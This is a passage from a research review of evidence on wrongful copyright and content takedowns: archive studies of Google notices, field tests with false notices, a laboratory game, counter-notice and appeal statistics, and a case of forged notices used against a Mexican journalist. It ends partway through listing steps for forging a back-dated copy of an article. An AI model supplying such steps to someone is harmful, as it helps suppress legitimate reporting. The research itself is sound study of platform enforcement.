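In 4.2% of requests, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender named. Some of these mistakes came from crude keyword searches. BPI, the British record-industry association, reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher* as the work of the singer Usher. An agent protecting HBO's series *Girls* reported an episode of *New Girl*. Other mismatches had no obvious explanation. For example, another HBO request identified a Dutch e-book as the series *Newsroom*.

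If the 4.2% rate holds across all the requests, about 4.5 million requests in six months were mistaken. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million because they apply the same margin of error, 2.29 percentage points, to every result. That margin is suitable for a share near 50%, but the margin for 4.2% is about 0.9 points, which narrows the likely range to roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million.

Some senders didn't notice that the sites they were targeting had shut down. One agent, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 requests during the six months about four large file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. The true rate of defects may be higher than the coders found. In 26% of cases they could not examine the material because it was no longer online, so they assumed the sender was right unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld from the archive some of the notices it had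 refused.

Seng used software to check more than three million notices from 2011 to 2015. Software can find an empty field but cannot judge fair use, so he measured a narrower range of errors. At least 5.5% of the notices did not describe a copyright work. At least 9.8% contained empty requests, misidentified the infringing site or gave addresses that no longer worked.

The share of notices with missing descriptions fell from 9.6% in 2013 to 0.05% in 2015, probably because Google tightened its submission form. But 7.3% of notices in 2015 still included a complaint with no web address to remove. Members of the trusted programme sent 98% of these complaints, so inexperience cannot be the explanation. They also sent most of the requests, so they were not necessarily more careless than other senders.

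Hardly any notices lacked the statements of good faith and accuracy that the statute requires. Each statement was missing from only 0.016% of the 2012 notices Seng studied, because Google's form can't be submitted until the sender ticks the boxes. The coders in the 2016 study also found only a handful of problems with these statements, but they doubted more than a quarter of the claims in the same sample, so a ticked box is little evidence that a complaint is accurate.

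### People who complain for themselves

The second archive study in the 2016 report covers Google Image Search, which received only about 33,000 of the 108 million requests. Urban and colleagues coded a random sample of 1,732. Copyright claimants sent 94.4% of these requests themselves, and most of the claimants were individuals or small firms. The coders doubted 70.2% of the requests.

One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample. She was involved in an online dispute about modelling photographs of her. She mostly used copyright complaints against forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. A few of her requests concerned professional portraits of her, in which the photographer would normally own the copyright. The coders classed all of her requests as questionable. Some of the posts may have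 defamed her, but copyright law gave her no right to have them removed. She sent nearly a million requests in six months across all of Google's services in the archive.

Excluding her requests, 36.8% of the image requests were questionable. The largest group, 15.1%, raised doubts about whether copyright was the right basis for the complaint. Many of these senders appeared in a photograph and wanted it removed for privacy. Others were businesses reporting product photographs, usually on a competitor's site. A French theme park wanted an image removed because it no longer matched the company's branding.

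Another 11.6% of the requests targeted possible fair use, more than half of it on news sites. In 6.1%, the sender was the person in the photograph, who usually doesn't own the copyright unless they took it themselves. About 1% concerned material probably in the public domain, such as drawings of Turkish costumes from the early 1800s. Only 2.9% failed to identify the material clearly.

Google told the researchers that it had removed 58.8% of the links in these image requests. The coders found no fault with 29.8% of the requests. Even if Google granted all of those, the remaining 29 percentage points of removals must have come from questionable requests. On these figures, at least four in ten questionable requests succeeded.

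Other people besides Miller also used copyright forms against unwelcome statements. *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, 2018) classified 9,890 requests to Google about pages on Israeli domains, from the same months of 2013, and found that 66% had nothing to do with copyright. Most of the requests concerned content that the sender called inaccurate, defamatory or misleading, and many resembled the delisting requests that Google has accepted from Europeans since 2014. Google offered no such procedure in 2013, so these senders may have used the copyright form because it was available. A few persistent senders like Miller could account for much of the 66%, because it is a share of requests rather than of people.

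Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren judged about 10% of the removals questionable. They thought around 5% of the whole sample were removals of material that probably did not infringe any copyright.

### Objections to the figures

The Nova Southeastern University blog post *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* sides with small copyright owners and attacks the 2016 report in detail. It objects that Google helped pay for the research and supplied nearly all of the data. Urban and colleagues had disclosed the funding and stated that no funder directed the work or reviewed the results before publication. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) later published the two archive studies in a peer-reviewed journal article.

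The objection about the data is harder to answer, and the researchers largely concede it. Google had received 99.4% of the notices they obtained, even without any about YouTube, and they warn that the results do not describe notices in general. A small web host that gets a few notices a month and has someone read each one might see a very different mix of notices.

The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the archive, so the post's further complaint that the researchers examined 1,826 requests rather than 108 million is weak. The post also suggests that they should have drawn a new image sample once they saw that one woman had sent half of it. She had sent about half of all the image requests, so a new sample would have included many of her requests again. However, six other senders account for more than half of the remaining image requests, so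 the error rate of a typical individual could be much higher or lower than 36.8%.

Nova Southeastern University's post also argues that the coders were too quick to see fair use, because remixes and cover versions often need a licence. Even if the coders were wrong about fair use every time, at least 21% of the web search requests and at least 25% of the image requests from people other than Miller would still be questionable.

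The critic has a stronger case in saying that the headline figures combine clerical errors with abuse. A notice that points to a page of search results may be a clumsy complaint about real piracy. Urban and colleagues themselves say that nobody could call the questionable requests invalid without investigating further. The safe harbour gives companies a reason to act even on defective notices, so Google could have been acting on about 97% of requests even if nearly 30% were bad, a combination the critic questions.

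The harm from a mistake depends on what the sender was trying to remove. About 70% of the web search requests targeted torrent sites, which help users share files, or search engines for downloadable files. A mistaken request against such a site may do the public very little harm. Urban and colleagues accept that some errors were minor, but argue that any mistake can affect somebody's speech and that even small percentages came to millions of requests. The image requests more often targeted social media posts, personal websites and blogs, and Miller's mostly targeted forums. Mistaken removals from these places are more likely to silence an individual.

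### Which senders make which mistakes

The web search and image search requests differ most in what was wrong with them. The table's image search figures exclude Miller.

| Defect | Web search (automated senders) | Image search (mostly individuals and small firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason to doubt the request | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Target material unclear | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Copyright work not identified | 4.6% | Negligible |
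| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Doubtful subject for a copyright complaint | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Sender may not own the copyright | Not reported | 6.1% |

The automated senders mostly made mistakes in identifying material. They worked for companies that owned valuable copyrights and understood the law, but their software matched the wrong title or reported a whole page of results. The image search senders usually made clear which picture they meant. Their mistakes were about whether they owned the picture, whether someone else was entitled to use it, or whether copyright had anything to do with their complaint. Including Miller raises the share of image requests with a doubtful subject from 15.1% to 60%.

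The division isn't perfect. Seng describes one person who entered "google" when asked for the address of the infringing material. The type of material may also explain part of the difference, since it is easier to point to a picture than to one song in a long list of files. But Google reported a similar pattern, at least in the overall error rate, saying in an account published by the American Bar Association that smaller-scale senders tended to make proportionately more errors.

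Most people who complain about AI answers will probably resemble the image search senders, with a single grievance and little knowledge of the law. A provider's form can require a record of the answer, much as Google's form required a description of the work. This would reduce identification errors, but those are not the main problem with complaints from individuals. Miller completed thousands of forms, but somebody still has to check whether the statement is false and, if it is true, whether the complainant has any right to have it suppressed.

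Complaints sent in bulk would need a different check. If a reputation-management firm used software to search AI answers for its clients' names and report every unfavourable result, it could easily repeat BPI's mistake with Usher and report true statements about other people with the same names. Before blocking anything, the provider would need to compare the employer, location and other details in the answer with those of the client.

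## Experiments on how providers respond to notices

In the archive studies, Google granted at least four in ten of the image requests that coders found questionable. A provider may grant a request even when it suspects the notice is wrong. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, call over-removal "often a rational choice", because providers face penalties for keeping unlawful material but hardly ever for removing lawful material.

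### The cost of keeping and the cost of removing

A short calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a provider thinks that a notice has a probability *p* of being valid. If it keeps the material and the notice was valid, it faces a liability of *L*, which includes damages and lawyers' fees. If it removes the material and the notice was invalid, it loses a benefit of *B*, such as a customer's fees or goodwill. On average, keeping the material costs *pL* and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The provider therefore does better to remove the material when

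*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the provider removes anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. When a notice has a 2% chance of being valid, the provider loses 1.98 on average by keeping the material and 0.98 by removing it. It would therefore grant a hundred such notices even though about 98 of them were invalid.

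The provider could pay someone to check each notice first, but a check is worth at most the cost of the mistakes it prevents. If *B* is €10, *L* is €990 and 70% of notices are valid, removing everything unchecked costs the provider an average of €3 per notice (30% of €10). Even a perfect check would have to cost less than €3 to be worthwhile, so having a lawyer review each notice would be too expensive.

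Real liabilities can be large. Fiala and Husovec mention a German hate speech law with fines of up to €50 million for providers that systematically failed to remove certain material within 24 hours. Urban and colleagues wanted to reform US copyright's statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, partly to reduce providers' "current bias toward takedown". A provider that removes lawful material mostly risks bad publicity, since its terms of service usually protect it from its own customers. To raise the threshold to 50%, the law would have to make a wrongful removal as harmful to the provider as a wrongful refusal.

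### Mill and Multatuli

Unlike researchers who classify archived notices, those who post a lawful text and then complain about it themselves know in advance that the complaint is unfounded. They also don't need the provider's cooperation, which is hard to get. When a group at Oxford surveyed the 15 members of a Dutch association of internet providers about how they handle notices, only five replied.

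The same group ran the first of these tests in 2003. Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung put part of the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which has long been out of copyright, on two websites, one with a large British provider and the other with a large American one. They complained to both companies on behalf of the chairman of the fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British company took its site down almost immediately, as Ahlert (2004) recounts in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, while the American company replied with detailed questions.

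In *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace*, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (2004) attribute the difference to the law. The American company followed the copyright statute and insisted on its wording about good faith and perjury, whereas the EU had no standard procedure. But the test covered only one company in each country, so the difference could equally have come from the companies. The American half of the test also has no final result. In *The Multatuli Project*, Nas (2004) notes that the researchers stopped when the next step would have been a fraudulent declaration, and that nothing suggested the company's staff had looked at the page. The company might have removed the page if it had received the declaration.

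One of the two providers removed the text. Erickson and Kretschmer overstate this result in their evidence review, where they report removal in nearly all cases.

Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom repeated the test with ten Dutch providers in 2004. She used an 1871 text by Multatuli, the pen name of Eduard Douwes Dekker. The page gave the date in its first line and ended with a statement that the work was in the public domain. Posing as "Mr. Droogleever", legal adviser to an invented E.D. Dekkers society, Nas complained to each provider from a Hotmail address. Seven of the ten removed the text.

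The hosting company Yourhosting did so within three hours. It told Droogleever that it normally required written proof but had made an exception for him. Another host, iFast, sent him its customer's home address, date of birth and telephone number, which he hadn't asked for, and took the site down after he complained again. Two of the access providers, Demon and Planet Internet, used a procedure that looked more careful. They sent Droogleever a questionnaire asking who he was and what proof he had. He returned it with a false address, the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and no new evidence, and both companies then told their customers to remove the page.

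The three providers that left the text online did so for different reasons. Freeler never dealt with the complaint. UPC doubted that Droogleever represented anyone and asked him to prove that the society existed. Only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read the page. Its lawyer replied that Dekker had died in 1887 and that copyright expires 70 years after an author's death. XS4ALL had spent years in court with Scientology over a customer's website, so it knew this area of law unusually well. Nas had worked at XS4ALL until 2002 and still advised the company, though she reports that she treated it like the other providers.

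Anyone who read the Multatuli page would have put the chance of a valid claim close to zero, so even a provider that removes pages at a 1% chance should have kept it. The removals are therefore poor evidence that providers weigh doubtful cases and decide to be cautious. They fit better with providers avoiding the work of checking, since removing a page takes less effort than reading it. One of the seven, Active 24, told Droogleever that it could not decide who was right in copyright matters.

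Nas also had the invented customer ignore every message. Several providers asked the customer to defend the page or take it down, and his silence gave them some reason to believe the complaint. She expected most real customers to reply or remove the material themselves if they had enough time. Her 70% is therefore a removal rate for uncontested false notices.

The rate is also imprecise. Even if Nas had picked the ten providers at random, seven removals would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The providers were mostly Dutch access and hosting companies in 2004, with a general address for complaints of every kind. A large platform today has specialist staff and software, which could make it either more careful or quicker to remove content. The test does show that a free email account was once enough to get a clearly lawful page taken down at several well-known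 companies, including two that had a verification procedure.

### Complaints about comments and search results in India

The next test concerned India's 2011 rules, which required providers to act within 36 hours on complaints about many kinds of speech, including defamation and anything "disparaging" or "relating to" gambling. The rules defined neither term. Such complaints resemble people's complaints about AI answers more closely than copyright disputes do.

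Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies and judged that six of them removed too much. He planted only one item, a comment on a news site. His other complaints were about material already online, which makes the test more realistic but means he couldn't be sure all of it was lawful. He asked search engines to drop three websites. Two offered online gambling and may have broken Indian law, while the third only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.

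One search engine removed the three websites, along with sections that offered games of skill such as chess, although its lawyers argued that the rules did not apply to search engines. The only one of the three sites to answer Dara's questions told him that it had received no warning or explanation. After a complaint about one comment on the campaign for a separate state of Telangana, a news site deleted all 15 comments under the article. Dara complained to another news site about a reader's comment welcoming a proposal to legalise sports betting. The site deleted that comment and the seven below it, some of which opposed the proposal.

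The count of six companies may be one too high. One company rejected the notice in writing, but the three websites still disappeared from its search results. Dara later heard an unconfirmed report that the company might have been using the search engine of another company in his sample. If so, only five of the seven companies decided to remove anything.

Only one company, a shopping site, kept everything. Dara had complained that a brand of nappies harmed children because it could cause rashes. The site's lawyers called the notice frivolous and threatened him with legal action. The second news site deleted its readers' comments but defended its own article about gambling, which it described as a set of viewpoints on a public issue. Dara concedes that this comparison is flawed, because the rules did not cover a site's own articles. Still, both companies refused on the merits when the complaint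 was about something they sold or had written, which is consistent with the incentive model for material with a high *B*. An AI company also writes its own answers, in a sense, but it earns almost nothing from a single answer about a stranger.

### Filters and parodies

The providers in these tests mostly had people handling complaints, whereas large platforms now leave many removals to software. In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) argue that outsiders can learn how such software behaves by giving it test material and observing the result. They tested platforms under Israel's notice-and-takedown rules with material they had created for the purpose. In designing the tests, they considered whether an automatic filter, such as YouTube's Content ID, was likely to recognise the material. Fiala and Husovec include the study among the field experiments in which providers complied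 too readily with false notices.

Other researchers would find it hard to run the same test everywhere. A platform's terms of use may forbid misleading posts, and a researcher who sends a false copyright notice in the US risks committing perjury. Perel and Elkin-Koren discuss these obstacles at length, along with the ethics of deceiving the companies. Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider his method unethical.

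Researchers can also track real uploads without intervening. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012. Over four years, 40.8% of the videos disappeared, and the researchers attribute 32.9% of those removals to copyright notices, which is about 250 videos, or 13% of the original group. They also cite 2018 work by Jacques and colleagues that attributed 32.1% of takedowns to algorithms and 6.4% to manual removal.

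The parody study is observational, because Erickson and Kretschmer neither sent the notices nor chose which videos would receive one. Copyright exceptions should have protected many of the parodies, but probably not all. Nobody knows how many of the 250 or so removals were mistakes, so the 13% is not an error rate and cannot be compared with Nas's 70%. However, the study covers far more material than the planted-notice tests, and the rights holders were real. According to Fiala and Husovec, it also found that removals followed rights holders' wishes and did not respond to changes in the law on parody. If anyone had been judging each video on its legal merits, removals would probably have responded to those changes.

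### A laboratory game with a dispute body

To test whether a different rule would reduce over-removal, researchers need to change only the rule. Fiala and Husovec did this in a laboratory at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019, with 148 social science students. The students played in pairs, one as the provider and the other as the uploader, but the instructions called these roles A and B and did not mention the internet.

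In each round, the provider saw a maze and had 15 seconds to decide whether it could be solved. "Yes" meant removing the material and "no" meant keeping it. Half of the mazes could be solved. The uploader had 30 seconds to study the same maze, since people usually know their own material better than a provider does.

Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and a removal cost the uploader 4. Each time the provider kept material it should have removed, its risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. Those earnings came to about 50 tokens, so the expected cost of each such mistake, *L*, was about 5. The cost to the provider of a wrongful removal, *B*, was zero unless the uploader objected, and at most 1 token if they did. The provider should therefore have removed the material whenever it saw more than about a 17% chance that the maze had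 a way through.

An uploader could pay 2 tokens to object to a decision, but a random draw discarded three out of four objections. If an objection got through, the provider could reverse its decision, and it lost a token if it refused. Uploaders could expect to lose tokens by objecting, because even if the provider had always reversed its decision, they would have recovered only 1 token on average for the 2 they paid.

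The providers got worse with practice, making the wrong decision 28% of the time in the first 15 rounds and 42% of the time in the last 15, which is not much better than chance. By then, 72% of their mistakes were wrongful removals, because they had learned to remove material when in doubt. The uploaders had also learned to give up more often, objecting to 12% of removals compared with 20% earlier.

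For about half of the students, the last 15 rounds included an independent dispute body. An uploader whose objection failed could appeal to it for a fee of 5 tokens. If the uploader won, the body restored the material and the uploader received 8 tokens in compensation. The provider had to cover the uploader's fee and pay further fees to the body. An uploader who lost got nothing back, which discouraged hopeless complaints. The table compares the last 15 rounds under the two sets of rules. Its first two rows are derived from the average shares of right and wrong decisions that Fiala and Husovec report.

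| Result | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful material that the provider first removed | 57% | 37% |
| Unlawful material that the provider first kept | 26% | 38% |
| First decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Removals that the uploader objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Uploader's average tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

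The prospect of paying for a wrongful removal made providers more willing to keep material, but it did little to help them tell good notices from bad ones. They removed lawful material less often and kept unlawful material more often, and the small fall in first-stage errors could have been due to chance. They became clearly more accurate only on the easy mazes, where the share of correct first decisions was 74% with the dispute body and 61% without it. On the difficult mazes it was about 55% under either rule, because a larger penalty for mistakes does not help a provider that cannot work out whether an accusation is true.

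Most of the improvement in the final outcomes came from the disputes. Uploaders took 90 of the 97 eligible cases to the dispute body and won 58 of them. But Fiala and Husovec programmed the body to decide every case correctly, whereas real adjudicators would get some wrong and take longer. The improvement from 58% to 75% is best read as the most that this arrangement could achieve with these players and fees.

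The rate of objections also depends on the design. Fiala and Husovec chose a 25% chance of being heard, which they considered generous, and a fee that made objecting unprofitable. The 12% rate in their game therefore cannot predict how many real people would object, and the figure in companies' own reports is often below 1%. But they assigned players to the two sets of rules at random, so the dispute body is the likely reason that objections rose from 12% to 44% of removals.

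A game in which students played for an average of €18 is a reasonable test of whether people respond to these incentives at all, but a weaker guide to how much a company would respond. A company has lawyers, handles notices in bulk and may care about its reputation. The game also had no complainants, and half the notices were valid, so it cannot show whether a dispute body would discourage people from sending false ones. The dispute body acted only when a player who had lost tokens brought it a case. In the rounds with that body, 110 of the 114 objections were to removals, so almost nobody challenged the unlawful material that providers had wrongly kept.

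## What people do when their material is wrongly removed

Copyright law lets uploaders send a counter-notice to get their material back, but by 2016 they rarely did. Urban and colleagues asked 29 online services and six large senders of takedown notices how the system worked in practice, according to *Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017a)*, Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry on the study. Only one service received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices received none. One copyright owner, which had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices, had seen seven counter-notices in two years. Two followed the owner's own clerical errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew the owner would never sue them there.

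### Why services saw so few counter-notices

The services thought most users were frightened. A typical notice reads like a threat, and a user who answers it and then loses in court could owe up to $150,000 for each work. Some services hesitated to encourage a counter-notice even when the notice was clearly invalid, because the user might face a film studio's lawyers.

Privacy was another worry. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands filed copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures, hoping to get the women's addresses from the counter-notices.

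People must also wait at least ten business days to get back material that some services removed within minutes. During the 2008 US presidential campaign, YouTube took down several of John McCain's videos because they contained clips from television programmes. Wendy Seltzer considers the videos a clear example of fair use, but McCain could not get them restored before the waiting period ended, less than a month before the election.

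Most services give an account a "strike" for each notice and close the account after too many. One service that closed accounts after three strikes noticed that users usually didn't contest the first two notices but were much more willing to contest the third. They could have objected earlier, so fear and ignorance don't fully explain why they didn't, and losing one video may not have been worth the effort of objecting.

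A critic of the report at Nova Southeastern University points out that the researchers did not interview anyone who had been the target of a notice. The explanations above are therefore the services' impressions of their users. The services also had a motive to call the procedure useless, since many wanted stronger penalties for false notices. Their counts of counter-notices are better evidence than their views on why there were so few.

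Whether anyone reads a notice before the material disappears depends on the service. Urban and colleagues sorted the services into three groups:

- **DMCA Classic**, the majority, received few enough notices for staff to review most of them.
- **DMCA Auto** services received huge numbers of computer-generated notices and processed them largely with software.
- **DMCA Plus** services went further than the law requires. They filtered uploads, blocked new copies of removed files or let trusted copyright owners take material down directly.

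Services in the second group tended to move into the third as they received more notices. Even human review did not guarantee a refusal. Four services removed everything they were asked to, and another, which had a board to review borderline notices, described each refusal as "betting the company". But several services always had a person check notices from small or first-time senders, whom they considered the most likely to be wrong. A few asked senders to withdraw doubtful notices, which can save an uploader from having to object.

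### What a notice does to later posting

Many creators know little about the rules. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)* summarises a large survey of people who make fan works, such as videos based on a favourite series. About 75% were unfamiliar with the DMCA, and those who knew of it could not describe it properly. Most saw the law or YouTube's filter as an obstacle to their creativity and legal rights, whether or not they understood it.

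In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked 1,212 US internet users how they would react to several imaginary situations. In one, they personally received a legal notice about something they had posted. In others, the government was monitoring the internet or had passed a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying. The table shows the share who said they would be somewhat or much less likely to do each thing listed.

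| Imagined situation | Speak or write about certain topics online | Share things they had made themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% |
| Vague cyberbullying law | 39% | 34% |

After learning that a friend had received a notice, 76% said they would be more careful about what they said. If they believed their own notice was mistaken, 34% would challenge it, 36% would not and 30% didn't know. Among those who would not challenge it or were unsure, 81% mentioned the cost and 66% the time. Women and younger people were less inclined to defend themselves.

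These are predictions about imaginary events, and people are often poor at predicting their own behaviour. Penney asked the same people about every situation rather than assigning each person to one at random, so an answer about one may have influenced the next. The survey also asked about challenging a notice *legally*, which may have made people think of lawsuits. More people might be willing to fill in a counter-notice form, which is free to send. Penney later found, in *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), that telling people about their rights can reduce the chilling effect.

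There is one large study of what people did. *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023) followed 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received copyright notices and analysed about 5.2 million of their tweets. It used an interrupted time series to compare the level and trend of tweeting before and after the notice. The accounts had been tweeting slightly more each day beforehand. Afterwards they tweeted less, and the daily trend turned downwards. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), describing an earlier version of the study, put the drop at 3.2%.

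The average fall of 3.2% in tweets is much smaller than Penney's 75%, but the two figures measure different things. If three-quarters of the accounts had cut their tweets by a little over 4% and the rest had changed nothing, the average fall would also be 3.2%. A small average fall can also include a few people who stopped posting altogether.

It is less certain that the notices caused the drop, because they were not sent at random. People who post more have more chances to attract a notice, so many of these accounts may have received theirs during an unusually busy period and then gone back to normal. That would also produce a rising trend before the notice and a falling one after it. A comparison group of equally busy accounts without notices would help rule this out. Penney, one of the researchers, told Lumen that the notices dated from January and February 2020, so the start of the pandemic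 may also have affected the later figures. The earlier version did not examine what the tweets said. Some of the missing ones may have been infringing, in which case the law was working as intended.

Copyright Alliance's *Section 512* (2017) raises a different objection to the claim that takedown notices have chilling effects. This copyright owners' group surveyed individual creators. Nearly all said they had never received a notice, and the group concluded that notices do not harm creativity. The survey does suggest that few creators deal with the problem directly, but it can't show how a notice affects those who receive one, because almost none of the respondents had. It also misses anyone who kept quiet after seeing what happened to a friend.

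### Disputes on YouTube

YouTube publishes the most detailed figures on objections. Nearly all its copyright actions come from Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files from approved copyright owners. When it finds a match, it makes a *claim* on the video and then blocks the video, tracks its audience or gives its advertising revenue to the owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Owners took the revenue in over 90% of claims in 2025, so most of the claimed videos stayed online.

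TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of that year's claims, or 0.51%. They won 67.4% of the disputes, and those who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where YouTube restores the video unless the copyright owner sues, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

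YouTube also has a web form that any copyright owner can use to request a removal. Uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of the removals made through it, or about 267,000. So, at least on YouTube, uploaders were using a process that services had described a decade earlier as practically unused.

Most of the abuse also came through the web form. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests made through it to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for the other copyright tools. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the examples of someone pretending to be a celebrity and a creator trying to remove a competitor's video. The 6% would not include real owners who object to a lawful parody, so it is not the share of requests that were wrong. A complaints form for AI answers would have to be open to everyone, like the web form, because anyone can be the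 subject of an answer.

A dispute rate of 0.51% could mean that Content ID is almost always right or that people rarely object when it is wrong. Out of a million claims at the 2025 rates, uploaders would dispute 5,100 and win about 3,440. Suppose they won every dispute over a mistaken claim and lost all the others. If 4,000 of the million claims were mistaken, 86% of the wronged uploaders objected and the procedure was working well. YouTube would publish the same figures if 100,000 claims were mistaken and only 3.4% of the wronged uploaders objected.

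The success rate shows that uploaders don't mostly dispute claims they have no chance of defeating. It can't be applied to the undisputed 99.5% of claims, because people tend to dispute the ones they expect to defeat. Disputes also aren't decided by a neutral judge. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant decides whether to accept the dispute, and that the claim expires if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days. Uploaders may therefore win many disputes over valid claims because the claimant didn't reply. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study by Berkowitz of 29 claims, in which owners accepted 8 disputes and let the other 21 claims expire.

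Arnórsson and colleagues also uploaded music of known copyright status to YouTube. In their preliminary results, Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because owners had supplied incomplete or unverified information about their rights. The recordings were not a random sample of what people upload, so the result does not show that half of all claims are mistaken. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that uploaders dispute so few claims because few are wrong.

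Some people leave a mistaken claim alone out of fear, and others because they have little to lose. The owner of a holiday video with 40 views loses almost nothing when a record company takes the advertising revenue. When a video is removed through the web form, the uploader loses the video and also gets a strike, which doesn't happen with a Content ID claim. Uploaders contest web form removals about 20 times as often as Content ID claims, though the web form's higher abuse rate probably explains some of that difference. In a French government survey from 2020, also described by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 58% of people whose uploads had been blocked said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. People who didn't care about a blocked upload may have forgotten it by the time of the survey, which would make the 58% too high. Still, the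 survey suggests that many people will object when they lose something they value and know how to ask for it back.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people two further ways to object, and they cover much more than copyright. Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform, which must review its decision. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. People can use both routes to challenge a removal or a platform's refusal to remove something they reported.

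In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures in the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Where platforms disclosed the results, they had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the original decisions. Reversal rates varied greatly between services.

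| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions challenged in Article 20 complaints, while its uploaders won 67% of their Content ID disputes. The two processes cover different kinds of decisions, but their rules probably affect the success rates too. A Content ID claimant who doesn't respond in time loses the dispute, whereas in an Article 20 complaint the person complaining has to persuade YouTube that it made a mistake. A success rate can therefore depend as much on who has to act, and by when, as on how many of the original decisions were wrong.

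The DSA also allows platforms to suspend people who abuse these procedures. In the same six months, Maynard counted about 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, over 1.5 million of them on YouTube, and 438 for clearly unfounded notices. People who objected to a decision were suspended far more often than people who reported someone else's material, though platforms may have received many more unfounded complaints than unfounded notices.

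Very few people go on to an outside body. Maynard found 14,989 out-of-court disputes in those six months, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Many of those rulings were made without judging the material, so the 85.5% doesn't show how often the platforms' moderation was wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this happens. The centre, one of the certified bodies, received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and made 10,285 decisions. In 72% of these decisions, the platform had not supplied the material, so the centre decided for the user by default. When it could review the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including defaults, 88% of decisions went against platforms, which is close to Maynard's figure.

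Even the 59% depends on which cases the centre was able to review. It disagreed with 52% of content removals and 63% of refusals to remove content. It disagreed with only 35% of account suspensions, the most common type of dispute, but platforms supplied the material in fewer than 150 of those cases. According to an earlier news report, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube said it had sent the centre nothing because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. YouTube has since begun to send some material.

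The dispute body in Fiala and Husovec's game restored the material itself, but decisions under Article 21 do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where two of them work. The outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases on TikTok but only about 13% on Meta's platforms. TikTok users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases, either because User Rights ruled for them and TikTok complied or because TikTok reversed its decision early in the proceedings. For users of Meta's platforms, the figure was below 7%.

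## Documented use of false notices to hide information about people

In January 2018, the Mexican journalist Daniel Sánchez reported that a video surveillance company hired by the governor of Campeche state had links to corruption and tax fraud. About two years later, he received an email signed by the "Compliance Department" of the European Union, saying that the article broke the GDPR. He left it online. His American hosting company, Digital Ocean, then received a copyright notice accusing him of copying the article. The notice linked to the same text on another website, with a different author and an earlier date.

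According to Rueckert's *The Gravediggers* (2023), Digital Ocean told Sánchez to take the article down or lose his whole site. He removed it after an unsuccessful appeal. To restore the article, he would have had to appear in a court in Arizona, which neither he nor the press-freedom groups he consulted could afford. Whoever sent this notice relied on forged evidence, whereas many of the individuals who misused Google's copyright form in 2013 had a real grievance but picked the wrong law.

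### How a back-dated copy works

The forgery takes little skill:

1. The sender copies a critical article to a blog or an invented news site.
2. The sender gives the copy an earlier date than the original, and sometimes a made-up author.
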